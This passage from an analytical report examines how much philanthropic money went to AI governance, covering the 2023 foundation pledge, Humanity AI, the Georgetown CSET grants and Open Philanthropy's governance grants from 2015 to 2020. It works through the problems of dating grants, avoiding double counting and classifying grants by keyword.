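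The Mozilla Foundation's *Mozilla joins philanthropic coalition, Vice President Harris to support public interest AI* (2023) makes the sum sound like a plan. It describes the ten funders as joining forces "to invest $200 million", with grants to focus on the five aims in the coming years. The Kapor Foundation wrote that they were "collectively deploying" the money, which could mean either planned spending or spending already under way.

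Journalists leaned further towards new money. Chronicle of Philanthropy's *10 Foundations Pool $200 Million for Efforts to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2023) put the pledge at the top of a list of notable new grant awards. But the foundations had not announced a pool. They had agreed to align and coordinate grants that each would go on making itself. Beasley, who wrote for the development news site Devex, opened with a coalition that "will invest" at least $200 million. Further down, the article has the foundations putting their investment so far at $200 million, with no figure yet for what they would add. (It also lists the Wallace Foundation, a different funder from the Wallace Global Fund, which would send a compiler to the wrong records.)

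MacArthur's version deserves the most weight because a foundation has little reason to understate its own promise, and "already investing" is the most specific wording any of the ten used. The $200 million therefore probably consists of grants the foundations had already made or budgeted, though some of the money may not have been paid by November 2023.

#### Which years?

None of the announcements gives a start or end date, which a yearly series needs. If the pledge covers grants from 2021 to 2023, it adds about $67 million to each of those years. If it goes back to 2017, it adds about $29 million a year and probably includes the $10 million that Omidyar Network promised to the Harvard and MIT fund, so that money would be in the series twice. If Mozilla's wording is right and the grants were still to come, the pledge adds almost nothing before 2024.

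#### Looking for the grants

The foundations didn't publish a list of grants or the share each of them contributed, so a compiler can only match grants to the pledge by purpose and date. In November 2023, the month of the announcement, the Ford Foundation (2023) approved $200,000 in core support for the AI Policy and Governance Working Group to develop policy frameworks for near-term and long-term harms of AI. The grant fits the pledge's aims closely, but its entry in Ford's database doesn't mention the pledge, and the amount is 0.1 percent of the $200 million pledged.

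Ford files this grant under the topic "Technology", so a compiler who looks for a category called "AI" or "governance" will miss it, although it is clearly a governance grant. Including the whole Technology topic would bring in grants that have nothing to do with AI. A keyword search finds this grant because its description contains the words "artificial intelligence".

A keyword search would probably miss many of Ford's other AI grants too. A Ford spokesperson told Beasley that the foundation mostly gives its AI grantees general operating support over several years. Such a grant to a civil rights group with a team working on algorithms may not mention AI.

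The working group's grant also shows how much of a pledge can be spent after the year donors announce it. The grant runs from October 2023 to September 2025. Counted by award date, all $200,000 belongs to 2023. If the group spent the money evenly, $25,000 belongs to 2023, $100,000 to 2024 and $75,000 to 2025. If every grant in the pledge had the same dates and was spent evenly, grantees would have spent only $25 million of the $200 million by the end of 2023.

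Older grants match the aims just as well. Gebru's Distributed AI Research Institute began in 2021 with $3.7 million from five funders, including MacArthur, Ford, Kapor and Open Society. Open Society and Mozilla also supported a pooled European fund for work on AI policy. The $200 million could include any of these grants, but no public record shows whether it does.

### Humanity AI, 2025 and 2026

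In October 2025 ten foundations announced a larger pledge, Humanity AI, of $500 million over five years. The MacArthur Foundation's *Humanity AI Commits $500 Million to Build a People-Centered Future for AI* lists the partners. Ford, Kapor, MacArthur, Mozilla, Omidyar Network and Packard had been part of the 2023 pledge. Democracy Fund, Heising-Simons, Open Society and the Wallace Global Fund did not return, and the Doris Duke Foundation, Lumina, Mellon and the Siegel Family Endowment were new. The priorities also shifted towards education, the arts and the economy; the other two were democracy and security.

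This time the partners stated a time period and explained how they would distribute the money. Each foundation makes "aligned" grants from its own budget, starting in autumn 2025. Some of the partners' money also goes into a common fund that Rockefeller Philanthropy Advisors manages. The Associated Press, in *Foundations want to curb AI developers’ influence with $500 million* (2025), described the common fund as new money for 2026.

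Aligned grants are harder to classify as new spending. MacArthur's president told the Associated Press that the foundation was increasing its grant to the Pulitzer Center, which supports journalism, as part of the effort. The partners have not published a rule on whether the whole grant or only the increase counts towards the $500 million.

Whether the two pledges overlap depends on which account of the 2023 sum is correct. If the ten foundations had already granted the $200 million by November 2023, as MacArthur's wording suggests, no grant counts towards both pledges, because Humanity AI's grants began two years later. Recipients may still have been spending the older grants in 2026. If the 2023 sum was a promise for the years ahead, any of the six foundations in both coalitions could count the same 2026 grant towards both pledges. Such double counting is least likely in the common fund,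 since its partners presented it as additional.

Grants with named recipients are so far a small part of the $500 million. MacArthur announced eight aligned grants totaling $10 million (MacArthur Foundation, *$10 Million to Advance AI By and For People*). The common fund followed on 12 May 2026 (Mellon Foundation, *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants*, 2026). According to the Ford Foundation's version of the announcement, *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants*, the fund awarded only $8 million: ten grants of $500,000, and $3 million for a project led by the research institute Data & Society on how communities can influence AI. It set aside the other $10 million for an open call later in the year.

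MacArthur's $10 million and the $8 million from the common fund make up 3.6 percent of the commitment. The true figure is higher, because the other nine partners make aligned grants too. Several recipients had also been in the 2017 fund (amounts in millions of dollars):

| Recipient | 2017 fund | MacArthur's aligned grants | Common fund, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Now | 0.66 | 2.00 | 0.50 |
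| Data & Society | 0.20 | 0.50 | 3.00 |
| New America | 0.25 | 1.00 | none |
| Human Rights Data Analysis Group | 0.30 | 0.50 | none |
| Pulitzer Center | none | 1.00 | 0.50 |

Because the group of grantees is so stable, a foundation can renew an old grant and report it under a new coalition's name. Mozilla received $250,000 from the 2017 fund and was later among the donors in 2023 and 2025, so a compiler has to check whether any money Mozilla gives away came from another foundation on the same list.

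The $10 million set aside in May had no recipients for months. Humanity AI opened the call on 10 September, with applications due on 21 October (Humanity AI, 2026). Its *Open Call for Proposals* (2026) offers American community-led projects between $75,000 and $1 million for up to three years. Advocates who want to write rules for AI in schools or workplaces can apply, but research-only projects cannot.

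## The grants to Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology

In January 2019 Open Philanthropy awarded Georgetown University $55 million to found the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank that advises American policymakers on how AI and other new technologies affect national security. It was the largest governance grant of the period, more than twice the total awarded by the Harvard and MIT fund. Unlike the foundations' 2023 pledge, the grant has one recipient, an exact amount and a fixed term. Even so, the yearly totals depend heavily on which year or years a compiler assigns the money to.

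According to Open Philanthropy's *Georgetown University* (2019), the grant was for five years. Counting it in the year it was awarded puts all $55 million in 2019 and none in the next four years. Spreading it evenly puts $11 million in each year from 2019 to 2023. The first method shows governance funding collapsing in 2020, when CSET was still growing.

The funder explained that the grant was large partly because a new center needs a long commitment to get started.

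A five-year award can change after it is made. Open Philanthropy wrote that it would have to reconsider its support if the center's founding director, Jason Matheny, who had run the research agency of the US intelligence services, left. Matheny had left by August 2021, but Open Philanthropy still gave the center more money.

### Renewals and other funders

Open Philanthropy added $8 million in January 2021. Its next general support grant was $38.92 million over three years, which Good Ventures' *Center for Security and Emerging Technology* (2021) dates to August of that year. The Hewlett Foundation's *Georgetown University* (2019) records a grant for CyberAI, a CSET project on AI and cybersecurity, and the foundation's *Georgetown University* (2022) records its renewal. The Rockefeller Foundation's *Georgetown University* records a smaller grant for work on the US government's use of generative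 AI.

| Funder | Awarded | Amount | Term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy, founding grant | January 2019 | $55,000,000 | 5 years |
| Hewlett, CyberAI | November 2019 | $2,000,000 | 24 months |
| Open Philanthropy, general support | January 2021 | $8,000,000 | Assumed to end with the founding grant |
| Open Philanthropy, general support | August 2021 | $38,920,000 | 3 years |
| Hewlett, CyberAI | March 2022 | $3,000,000 | 36 months |
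| Rockefeller, generative AI in government | November 2023 | $250,000 | 15 months |

These grants come to $107.2 million, of which Open Philanthropy gave 95 percent.

The table leaves out a few grants. CSET announced $250,000 from the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation for CyberAI, and another $500,000 a year later. CSET did not list McGovern among its supporters in August 2021, so the first grant probably came after that and the second in 2022 or 2023. The August 2021 list included the Public Interest Technology University Network, without an amount. Open Philanthropy also gave CSET $3.33 million over three years to study risky research in the life sciences, but classified the grant as biosecurity.

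That biosecurity grant probably explains a mismatch in the figures for 2021. In August of that year, CSET announced that Open Philanthropy had increased its funding by $42 million, and Georgetown's student newspaper, The Hoya, reported this as a single grant in *CSET Receives $42 Million Grant, Set to Self-Fund Through 2025*. None of the awards above is for $42 million, but two of them, $38.92 million and $3.33 million, add up to $42.25 million, so CSET most likely announced them together. Adding the $42 million from the news to the two amounts in the funder's database would count the same money twice.

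### The same money in three series

Converting the awards into yearly spending requires deciding when each grant started and how fast CSET spent it. The middle column below uses the grant terms as stated. The founding grant runs from 2019 to 2023, the January 2021 grant from 2021 to 2023, and the August 2021 grant for 36 months from September 2021. Hewlett's first grant runs from CyberAI's launch in January 2020, and the last two grants run from their award dates.

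The right-hand column is based on what CSET expected. Its August 2021 announcement described more than $100 million for 2019 to 2025, and The Hoya reported that the center could now sustain itself through 2025. Here, CSET spends $11 million of Open Philanthropy's money in each of 2019 and 2020, then spreads the remaining $79.9 million evenly over 2021 to 2025. The other funders' grants are unchanged.

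| $ million | By award | Spread over stated terms | Spread to last through 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 57.0 | 11.0 | 11.0 |
| 2020 | 0 | 12.0 | 12.0 |
| 2021 | 46.9 | 19.0 | 17.0 |
| 2022 | 3.0 | 27.4 | 16.8 |
| 2023 | 0.3 | 27.7 | 17.0 |
| Total | 107.2 | 97.1 | 73.8 |

If grants are counted in the year they were awarded, CSET's funding falls almost to zero between 2019 and 2023. If they are instead spread through 2025, annual funding grows by about half over the same period, and almost a third of the money remains unspent at the end of 2023. The two methods give similar totals for 2021 to 2023, $50.2 million by award year and $50.8 million spread through 2025, so a compiler who checked only those years could conclude that the method makes no difference. For 2019 and 2020 combined, the totals are $57 million and $23 million, respectively.

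The 2025 series is probably closer to actual spending than the one based on stated terms. CSET had more than 50 full-time staff in August 2021. At $300,000 per person, the rate Farquhar used for company researchers, the $17 million in the 2025 series would pay for about 57 people, and the $27 million based on stated terms would pay for about 90. This is only a rough check, because CSET may have grown after 2021 and also buys data.

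The donors' tax return also fits the 2025 series better than the stated terms. Good Ventures Foundation's *Return of Private Foundation* shows $17.89 million paid to Georgetown for CSET between July 2022 and June 2023. Over the same twelve months, Open Philanthropy's general support comes to $26.6 million on the stated terms and $16.0 million in the 2025 series. The comparison isn't conclusive, because another charity may have paid part of the grant and Georgetown may not have spent the payments immediately.

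Neither version is accurate for CSET's first year. A think tank that starts with no staff can't immediately spend at its full rate, so CSET probably spent less than $11 million in 2019 and more in later years.

Sources give three different years for that one payment. Good Ventures reported it on the 2022 version of the form because its tax year began in July 2022. Grantable's *Good Ventures Foundation*, a profile on a grant-search site, lists it under 2023. GrantExec's *Good Ventures Foundation*, on a similar site, lists it under 2024 and wrongly places Georgetown in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Someone who merged the three sources by year would count the payment three times, for a total of $53.7 million, nearly as much as the founding grant.

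### How much of it is AI governance research?

CSET publishes on AI policy, but also on the semiconductor industry, the technical workforce and biotechnology, and builds data tools for tracking research around the world. By August 2021 it had produced more than 120 reports. The Hoya lists military AI, robotics patents and small data (methods that need few training examples) among CSET's subjects. The center's CyberAI project also covers hacking of AI systems, disinformation and cybersecurity teaching in American high schools.

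One argument for counting the grants in full is that Muehlhauser marked the founding grant as more than 90 percent governance in Open Philanthropy's list of its governance grants up to 2020. Most of CSET's other subjects also have a plausible link to AI. Advanced AI needs chips and skilled people, so export controls on chips and visa rules for engineers are among the main ways a government can influence who builds it. Leaving out the chip and workforce reports would exclude some of the most practical governance research. Open Philanthropy meant the August 2021 grant particularly for CSET's work on security and AI, although it was general support.

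Muehlhauser's figure deserves some weight because he also handled the founding grant for the funder and knew what it was for. He called these shares guesses, though, and they cover training and advice for governments as well as research. CSET does a lot of training and advising. One of its founding goals was to prepare staff and students for policy jobs, and by 2021 former employees were working at the National Security Council and in Congress. An estimate that counts training as field-building rather than research would have to exclude some of the money, even if all of it served governance. Muehlhauser's figure also dates from 2020, before the renewals. By the time of Hewlett's second grant, CSET described its focus as AI, advanced computing and biotechnology.

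CSET may also regrant some of the money. Granted AI's *Foundational Research Grants* describes a CSET programme that funds outside work on technical topics related to AI and national security. If CSET pays for the programme from general support, a compiler who follows money to its final user should move those grants out of CSET's total and into technical research.

Excluding all of the CSET grants would go too far, because many of the center's reports recommend policies on AI, and the founding grant was meant to fund advice to policymakers. A compiler could exclude them by counting only research on how societies should control AI. CSET was set up to study security and emerging technologies, with AI as its initial focus, and some research of that kind wouldn't qualify. A count of robotics patents in China, for example, helps a government compare itself with a rival but doesn't examine any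 rule or institution for AI.

The most defensible choice is to count most of the general support and leave out the biosecurity grant, but "most" covers a wide range. Counting 90 percent of the founding grant adds $49.5 million to governance research, while counting 50 percent adds $27.5 million. The $22 million difference is almost as large as the entire Harvard and MIT fund. The 2019 total also depends on how the grant is dated. The founding grant adds $55 million to that year if all of it is counted when awarded, but $5.5 million if half of it is counted and spread over five years.

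An automatic search for "AI" in the stated purposes of grants would do worse than any of these guesses. On the Good Ventures return, the stated purpose of the $17.89 million payment is the center's name, which contains neither "AI" nor "governance". Georgetown received two other payments that year: $1.18 million for the biotechnology project and $239,061 for a fellowship on AI and cybersecurity. The search would find only the fellowship, about 1 percent of the $19.3 million total. Open Philanthropy's *Georgetown University Policy Fellowship* (2022) describes that grant without mentioning CSET, so it may not belong to the center.

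### Why Georgetown's accounts don't help

CSET's spending figures could settle the dating, but Georgetown's Form 990 doesn't report them separately. A Form 990 covers the whole legal entity that files it, and CSET is part of Georgetown University, so the salaries of CSET's analysts are in the same totals as those of professors of medicine. Grantable's profile *Georgetown University* describes research as a single activity, with more than 2,600 research projects in the year to June 2024.

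Only the center's internal budget would show whether Georgetown kept part of the grant for buildings and administration, and in which years. If the 10 percent cap on overheads that Coefficient Giving now applies to universities had applied in 2019, Georgetown could have kept up to $5 million of the $55 million.

Spending is much easier to follow at a separately incorporated nonprofit, which files its own annual return. ProPublica, an American news organisation, publishes figures from these returns. Its *Good Ventures Foundation* page, for example, shows expenses rising from $153 million in the year to June 2019 to $423 million in the year to June 2023. Good Ventures is a funder, but a separately incorporated think tank files returns too. If CSET had been one, its first returns would probably have shown a jump in revenue, because American accounting rules usually have a charity record an unconditional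 multi-year gift at once. Its expenses would have shown what the center spent each year, so there would be no need to choose between the columns above.

Recorded expenses can also differ from cash paid, especially for grantmakers. Good Ventures recorded $369.4 million in grants for the year to June 2023 but paid out $320.9 million in cash. The gap is much smaller at a think tank, which mostly pays salaries.

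Even a separate return for CSET wouldn't show what share of its spending was on AI. In the year Good Ventures paid CSET $17.89 million, it also paid $1.53 million for "AI policy and governance" to the Center for a New American Security, a Washington defence think tank. The think tank is its own legal entity, so a compiler can look up its total spending for any year. But AI is only one of its subjects, so the compiler has to work out the AI share from the purpose the donor wrote on the grant.

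## Open Philanthropy's own list of governance grants, 2015 to 2020

The best single source for the first half of the period is a footnote in Muehlhauser's 2020 post on Open Philanthropy's governance programme. It lists the 37 grants the funder had made at least partly for their hoped-for effect on AI governance, including the founding grant to CSET, and gives a rough share of each grant's money that went to governance. The share was over 90 percent for 22 grants, 35 to 90 percent for four, and under 35 percent for 11.

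Muehlhauser investigated several of the grants himself, so these shares fill the gap that every other source leaves for general support grants, but they are still guesses. He chose the cut-offs for convenience and said the shares played no official role in budgeting. He wrote that the governance portion is typically unknown for grants that also paid for other work.

### Putting amounts to the names

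The footnote lists short names with links to the funder's grant pages but no amounts, so a compiler has to match each name to a record. A few matches require some judgement.

"FHI at Oxford University, renewal (2020)" could refer to either of two Open Philanthropy grants to the Future of Humanity Institute. *Future of Humanity Institute — New DPhil Positions* records $939,263 in February 2020, and *Future of Humanity Institute — Research Scholars Programme* records $1,586,224 in May. The May grant is the better match because Muehlhauser's list runs roughly from newest to oldest, and this entry comes just before a grant from June, well away from the February ones.

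Open Philanthropy made two grants to the UCLA School of Law a month apart in 2017. A copy of its grants database that the GitHub user riceissa (2017) saved that August lists one grant of $776,095 under global catastrophic risks and one of $1,536,222 under AI risk. The larger grant fits Open Philanthropy's list of governance grants.

Open Philanthropy made a grant in 2020 to 80,000 Hours, a charity that gives career advice. Good Ventures' *80,000 Hours — General Support (2020)* lists the amount as $2,893,125, while Open Philanthropy's database lists $3,457,284. The funder sometimes revises amounts after an award, so the higher figure, which the table uses, may include a later addition.

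| Year | Grant | Amount | Governance share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | Future of Life Institute | $1,186,000 | Under 35% |
| 2016 | George Mason University, for Hanson | $264,525 | Over 90% |
| 2016 | Electronic Frontier Foundation | $199,000 | 35–90% |
| 2016 | AI Impacts | $32,000 | 35–90% |
| 2016 | Future of Life Institute | $100,000 | Under 35% |
| 2017 | OpenAI | $30,000,000 | 35–90% |
| 2017 | UCLA, for Parson and Re | $1,536,222 | Over 90% |
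| 2017 | Yale, for Dafoe | $299,320 | Over 90% |
| 2017 | Center for a New American Security, for Danzig | $260,000 | Over 90% |
| 2017 | Future of Humanity Institute | $1,995,425 | Under 35% |
| 2017 | Future of Life Institute | $100,000 | Under 35% |
| 2018 | Future of Humanity Institute, for Dafoe | $429,770 | Over 90% |
| 2018 | Center for a New American Security, for Danzig | $400,352 | Over 90% |
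| 2018 | Wilson Center | $400,000 | Over 90% |
| 2018 | AI Impacts | Not counted | 35–90% |
| 2018 | Future of Humanity Institute | $12,250,810 | Under 35% |
| 2018 | 80,000 Hours | $510,000 | Under 35% |
| 2018 | Future of Life Institute | $250,000 | Under 35% |
| 2019 | CSET | $55,000,000 | Over 90% |
| 2019 | 80,000 Hours | $4,795,803 | Under 35% |
| 2020 | Scholarships for AI policy careers | $593,540 | Over 90% |
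| 2020 | WestExec | $540,000 | Over 90% |
| 2020 | Wilson Center, expansion | $496,540 | Over 90% |
| 2020 | Center for a New American Security, for Scharre | $116,744 | Over 90% |
| 2020 | Center for International Security and Cooperation, Stanford | $67,000 | Over 90% |
| 2020 | Center for a New American Security, planning grant | $24,350 | Over 90% |
| 2020 | Eight others: MIT, CSIS, RHGM, GovAI, World Economic Forum, Lohn, RAND, Wilson Center renewal | Not counted | Over 90% |
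| 2020 | 80,000 Hours | $3,457,284 | Under 35% |
| 2020 | Future of Humanity Institute | $1,586,224 | Under 35% |
| 2020 | Oxford University | $776,271 | Under 35% |

The 28 grants with a listed amount total $117.7 million. The sums below leave out the other nine, but the calculation ends with an allowance for them.

Some of the listed amounts were revised after the grant date. The 2018 grant to the Future of Humanity Institute was a package of awards worth up to £13.4 million over three years, part of it conditional on hiring. Open Philanthropy's *Future of Humanity Institute — Work on Global Catastrophic Risks* puts the commitment at $12,250,810 and lists five revisions, the last in January 2021. The full amount is dated July 2018, including money committed more than two years later.

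The list also has gaps. It includes grants to 80,000 Hours from 2018, 2019 and 2020, but not a $1,125,000 grant from March 2017 that appears in riceissa's copy of the database. It also omits a $100,000 grant to the Future of Life Institute that Good Ventures dates to October 2019. Even at the top of the lowest band, the two grants would add only about $0.4 million to the governance total.

### The range

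Let A be the sum of the grants marked over 90 percent, B the sum of those marked 35 to 90 percent, and C the sum of those marked under 35 percent. The table gives A = $60.4 million, B = $30.2 million and C = $27.0 million. The low estimate takes the bottom of every band, which for C is zero, and the high estimate takes the top:

Low = 0.9A + 0.35B = 54.4 + 10.6 = $65.0 million

High = A + 0.9B + 0.35C = 60.4 + 27.2 + 9.5 = $97.1 million

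By year of award, in millions of dollars:

| Year | Grants on the list | Amount counted | Low | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 1 | 1.2 | 0 | 0.4 |
| 2016 | 4 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| 2017 | 6 | 34.2 | 12.4 | 29.8 |
| 2018 | 7 | 14.2 | 1.1 | 5.8 |
| 2019 | 2 | 59.8 | 49.5 | 56.7 |
| 2020 | 17 | 7.7 | 1.7 | 3.9 |
| Total | 37 | 117.7 | 65.0 | 97.1 |

The total would reach either end of the range only if Muehlhauser's guesses were off in the same direction for every grant. With 37 grants of similar size, that would be very unlikely, because errors in both directions would mostly cancel. But two grants, to CSET and OpenAI, make up 72 percent of the money, so errors would cancel much less.

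The low estimate certainly undercounts the 11 grants in the bottom band. It counts none of their money, although Muehlhauser listed only grants with some governance motive. The band for one grant can be checked against outside figures. Open Philanthropy's 2015 grant to the Future of Life Institute, which is in the "under 35 percent" band, went into the Musk round. Governance research made up 27 percent of that round on the strict count, which fits the band, and 43 percent on the generous count, which doesn't.

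The six counted grants from 2020 in the top band average about $306,000. If the nine uncounted grants averaged the same, they would add $2.3 million to the low estimate and $2.7 million to the high one. That would barely change the total, but it would more than double the low estimate for 2020.

### OpenAI

In March 2017 Open Philanthropy recommended $30 million for OpenAI, then a nonprofit, at $10 million a year for three years. Muehlhauser guessed that 35 to 90 percent of the grant counted as governance, which adds between $10.5 million and $27 million to the total. That $16.5 million difference is just over half of the gap between the low and high estimates, and the other 36 guesses account for the rest.

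Even the lower figure looks high for a research laboratory. Good Ventures' *OpenAI — General Support* describes most of OpenAI's work at the time as advancing the state of the art in technical AI research. Farquhar counted OpenAI's safety staff entirely as technical. Also, 35 percent of the grant is $3.5 million a year, more than he forecast for all strategy work in 2017.

The board seat that came with the grant is probably the best explanation for the high share. According to Open Philanthropy (2017), the grant started a partnership in which Holden Karnofsky, the funder's executive director, would join OpenAI's board and, with one other member, oversee its safety and governance work. Muehlhauser's definition of governance work includes influence on companies, so it covers a grant that gave the funder a say in how a leading AI developer was run. Muehlhauser may also have had OpenAI's policy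 research in mind, since he praises several of its reports in the same post.

Neither reason justifies counting $10.5 million as governance *research*. A seat on a board does not produce papers. A compiler counting only research should use a figure below Muehlhauser's band for this grant, and could reasonably leave the grant out of the main figure and report it separately.

### Without the two largest grants

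Without CSET and OpenAI, 26 counted grants worth $32.7 million remain, made up of $5.4 million in A, $0.2 million in B and $27.0 million in C.

| Grants included | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| All counted grants | $65.0 million | $97.1 million |
| Without OpenAI | $54.5 million | $70.1 million |
| Without CSET | $15.5 million | $42.1 million |
| Without either | $5.0 million | $15.1 million |

Allowing for the nine uncounted grants, the last row becomes roughly $7 million to $18 million. With or without that allowance, the largest funder in the field spent perhaps $1 million to $3 million a year on governance over six years, excluding two funding decisions.

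The high estimate is now three times the low one, compared with one and a half times for the full list, because most of the remaining money is in grants that Muehlhauser marked under 35 percent. Grants to the Future of Humanity Institute and 80,000 Hours account for $8.6 million of the $15.1 million in the high estimate.

Neither the institute nor 80,000 Hours was mainly a governance organisation. Open Philanthropy's 2018 package for the institute covered AI risks, biosecurity and "macrostrategy", the study of what matters most for humanity's long-run future. The largest parts went to a training programme, biosecurity researchers and the Governance of AI programme. Because the package had three main purposes, counting 35 percent of it as governance is plausible. That share is harder to defend for 80,000 Hours, which gives advice on many careers. The three grants to 80,000 Hours add $3.1 million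 to the high estimate.

The grant on the list that least resembles governance funding went to Oxford University in 2020. Good Ventures describes it as support for a new office that the Centre for Effective Altruism would share with the Future of Humanity Institute and two other organisations. A 35 percent share would count $272,000 of office costs as AI governance spending.

The middle of the range is probably too high for these broad grants, so a single estimate for the remainder is better taken from the lower half.

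### Against technical safety

The same database shows what the funder gave for technical safety, but subtraction can't separate that from governance spending, because the part of a mixed grant that didn't go to governance isn't necessarily technical safety. For the Future of Humanity Institute, that part includes biosecurity. For OpenAI, it includes research that made AI more capable, and Muehlhauser mentions alignment (keeping AI systems to their intended aims) as only one of the things the grant supported.

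riceissa's copy allows a fairly clean comparison for the first years. In August 2017 the funder had published 11 grants under AI risk, worth $43.7 million. (The Yale grant from the month before had not appeared yet.) OpenAI alone was $30 million of this. Three grants were plainly technical: $5.6 million to the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, $2.4 million to the Montreal Institute for Learning Algorithms and $0.5 million to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. They add up to $8.5 million. Six of the others, leaving OpenAI aside, are on Muehlhauser's list, and his bands give them $1.7 million to $3.1 million for governance. Technical work therefore received about three to five times as much, before adding the technical part of the grants to the Future of Life Institute and the Future of Humanity Institute.

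Later technical grants include $5.9 million for three yearly classes of fellowships for doctoral students in AI, according to Open Philanthropy's *Open Phil AI Fellowship — 2018 Class* and its records for 2019 and 2020. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute received $2.65 million over two years from 2019, according to Open Philanthropy. Longterm Wiki's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative — CHAI Collaboration (2019)*, a copy of the funder's record, lists another $705,000 for the Berkeley centre's work. Together with the three early grants, these total $17.7 million. The full total is higher because this figure omits some grants, including two earlier ones to the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative.

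| 2015 to 2020 | Governance | Technical safety |
|---|---|---|
| Without CSET and OpenAI | $5.0–15.1 million | At least $17.7 million |
| With CSET | $54.5–70.1 million | At least $17.7 million |
| With CSET and OpenAI | $65.0–97.1 million | At least $17.7 million, plus some part of OpenAI's |

Whether Open Philanthropy gave more to governance or to technical safety therefore depends largely on whether CSET is included. Without CSET, technical safety grants were more than three times the low figure for governance. They also exceeded the high figure, though the allowance for uncounted grants would roughly close that gap.

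The $30 million OpenAI grant counts partly as governance and partly as technical safety. If $27 million of it is counted as governance, at most $3 million is left for everything else; if $10.5 million is, at most $19.5 million is left. A compiler who treats the funder's whole AI category as technical safety and then adds Muehlhauser's governance grants counts the same money twice.

Searching only that category for governance grants would miss at least 11 of the listed grants, worth $24.5 million, which are filed under global catastrophic risks or community building. Open Philanthropy's *Center for a New American Security — Outreach on Technological Risk* is one of them, although Muehlhauser marked it over 90 percent governance. Leaving out all 11 would cut the high estimate by $9.0 million.

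### What the funder meant by governance

Muehlhauser's shares measure governance in the funder's sense, which is wider than governance research in one direction and narrower in another.

It is wider because it includes practice and influence. For example, Open Philanthropy funded seminars at the Wilson Center, a policy forum in Washington, to inform policy decisions and to "identify and empower influential experts", according to Longterm Wiki's *Wilson Center — AI Policy Seminar Series*. Muehlhauser describes their audience as congressional and executive branch staff. The scholarships train people for policy careers, and the two grants for Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, paid for outreach. Together these five grants total $2.2 million, or 40 percent of the top band excluding CSET. Removing them lowers the low estimate for the remainder from $5.0 million to $3.0 million.

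The "over 90 percent" band itself also looks high for the Danzig grants, judging by the public description. Good Ventures' *CNAS — Technological Risks and National Security* describes the first grant as letting him finish a manuscript on risks from advanced technology in general, with biosecurity as one example. Muehlhauser may have known, however, that AI took up most of the work.

The definition is narrower because the funder judged grants by their likely effect on transformative AI. A grantee could have no interest in transformative AI, and a project could deal with an immediate policy problem, as long as the funder saw a decent chance that the work would improve the eventual outcome. UCLA's lawyers and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, could both qualify.

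The list still leaves out much of the field. Research on biased hiring software, facial recognition or the rights of people whom an algorithm has refused a benefit would have qualified only if it had some bearing on a far larger change. The list includes none of the money that the Harvard and MIT fund awarded from 2017, though some of it paid for work on how governments should oversee algorithms. By the counts used earlier, between $1.9 million and $10.2 million of that fund went to governance. This is close to the total of Open Philanthropy's list without its two largest entries, so an estimate based on the list alone could miss a second body of work of similar size.

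The funder also held back where it could not tell whether a policy would help. Muehlhauser's examples include tighter regulation in the United States and Europe, which might reduce catastrophic risks, or might increase them by moving development to countries with lower safety standards. He shows the effect on a grant's value with a small calculation. Suppose a $1 million grant has a 40 percent chance of producing 100 units of benefit and otherwise does nothing. Its expected value is 0.4 × 100 = 40 units. Now suppose there is also a 20 percent chance that it does 100 units of harm:

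0.4 × 100 + 0.2 × (−100) = 20 units

The second grant is worth half as much, although it is still twice as likely to do good as harm. Muehlhauser met this problem more often in governance than in some of the funder's other areas, such as grants to machine learning researchers. It probably helps explain why so much of the money went to institutions, training and research on which goals to pursue, and little to campaigns for particular laws. Low governance spending in these years therefore partly reflects the funder's doubts, so it isn't a reliable measure of how much good work was available.

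### Why the yearly sums jump

Muehlhauser warns that annual spending "fluctuates greatly" depending on how much staff time the funder could devote to the area and which opportunities happened to be available and discovered that year.

In the table by year, the high estimate rises from $0.5 million in 2016 to $29.8 million in 2017, falls to $5.8 million in 2018, rises to $56.7 million in 2019 and falls to $3.9 million in 2020. Despite the drop in dollars, 2020 had the most grants, 17 of the 37 on the list. There were two in 2019, and without CSET the low estimate for that year would be zero.

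Small grants also take staff time, and several from 2020 were explicitly exploratory. Open Philanthropy gave the Center for a New American Security $24,350 to look into possible governance projects, and another $116,744 in October. Stanford's Center for International Security and Cooperation received $67,000 to explore projects on AI accidents and competition between countries (Longterm Wiki's *Center for International Security and Cooperation — AI Accident Risk and Technology Competition*). If any of these grants led to a larger one, the larger grant would be recorded in a later year than the staff work that led to it.

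Some of the swings between years arise only because each grant is counted in a single year. OpenAI's grant was for $10 million a year, so spreading it over its term cuts the 2017 range from $12.4–29.8 million to $5.4–11.8 million and adds $3.5–9.0 million to each of the next two years. Spreading CSET's founding grant in the same way would remove most of the 2019 peak. The remaining jumps are small in dollars, and for a programme of this size the six-year total is a better guide than any single year.

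## Keyword searches and Candid data in the AIMS Philanthropy Project

Muehlhauser had inside knowledge of Open Philanthropy's grants. For most other funders, a compiler has only a line of text per grant and must search for keywords or subject codes to find the AI grants. In 2021 the AIMS Philanthropy Project at Indiana University searched five sources this way and arrived at a total of $2.58 billion for AI, machine learning and data science. It did not separate out AI governance, which received perhaps 3 percent of that money.

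### How Candid sorts its records

Candid processes data on nearly two million organisations a year, according to Griñó (2023) in *Open for comment*. Users have mainly reached this data through Foundation Directory, which covers funders and their grants, and GuideStar, where Candid profiles nonprofits using Form 990 and details the nonprofits add themselves.

Candid tags its records with codes from its own classification. Candid's *Taxonomy API* divides this classification into five facets: subject, population, organisation type, transaction type and support strategy. Climate change, for example, has the subject code SC02. A machine-learning model called the autocoder assigns many of the codes, especially for grants.

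Candid's taxonomy had no subject code for AI until November 2024. Griñó (2024), in *Candid updates its taxonomy with community input*, explains that AI work would previously have appeared only under "Computer science". That code suits a grant for better algorithms, but someone compiling AI governance grants would hardly look there for a law school's study of liability for harm caused by algorithms. The update added "Artificial intelligence" as a subject, but Griñó mentions no separate code for AI governance, so users still have to read the AI grants and sort them by hand.

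Candid's new AI code depends partly on keywords. For each new subject, Candid's staff wrote a search strategy to find relevant grants, using words such as "femicide" and "violence against women" for gender-based violence. They then trained a new autocoder and ran it on older records. The AI code could therefore repeat some of the errors of a keyword search. At the time of the update, GuideStar and Foundation Directory kept the old codes, and only Candid's new combined site was to use the new ones.

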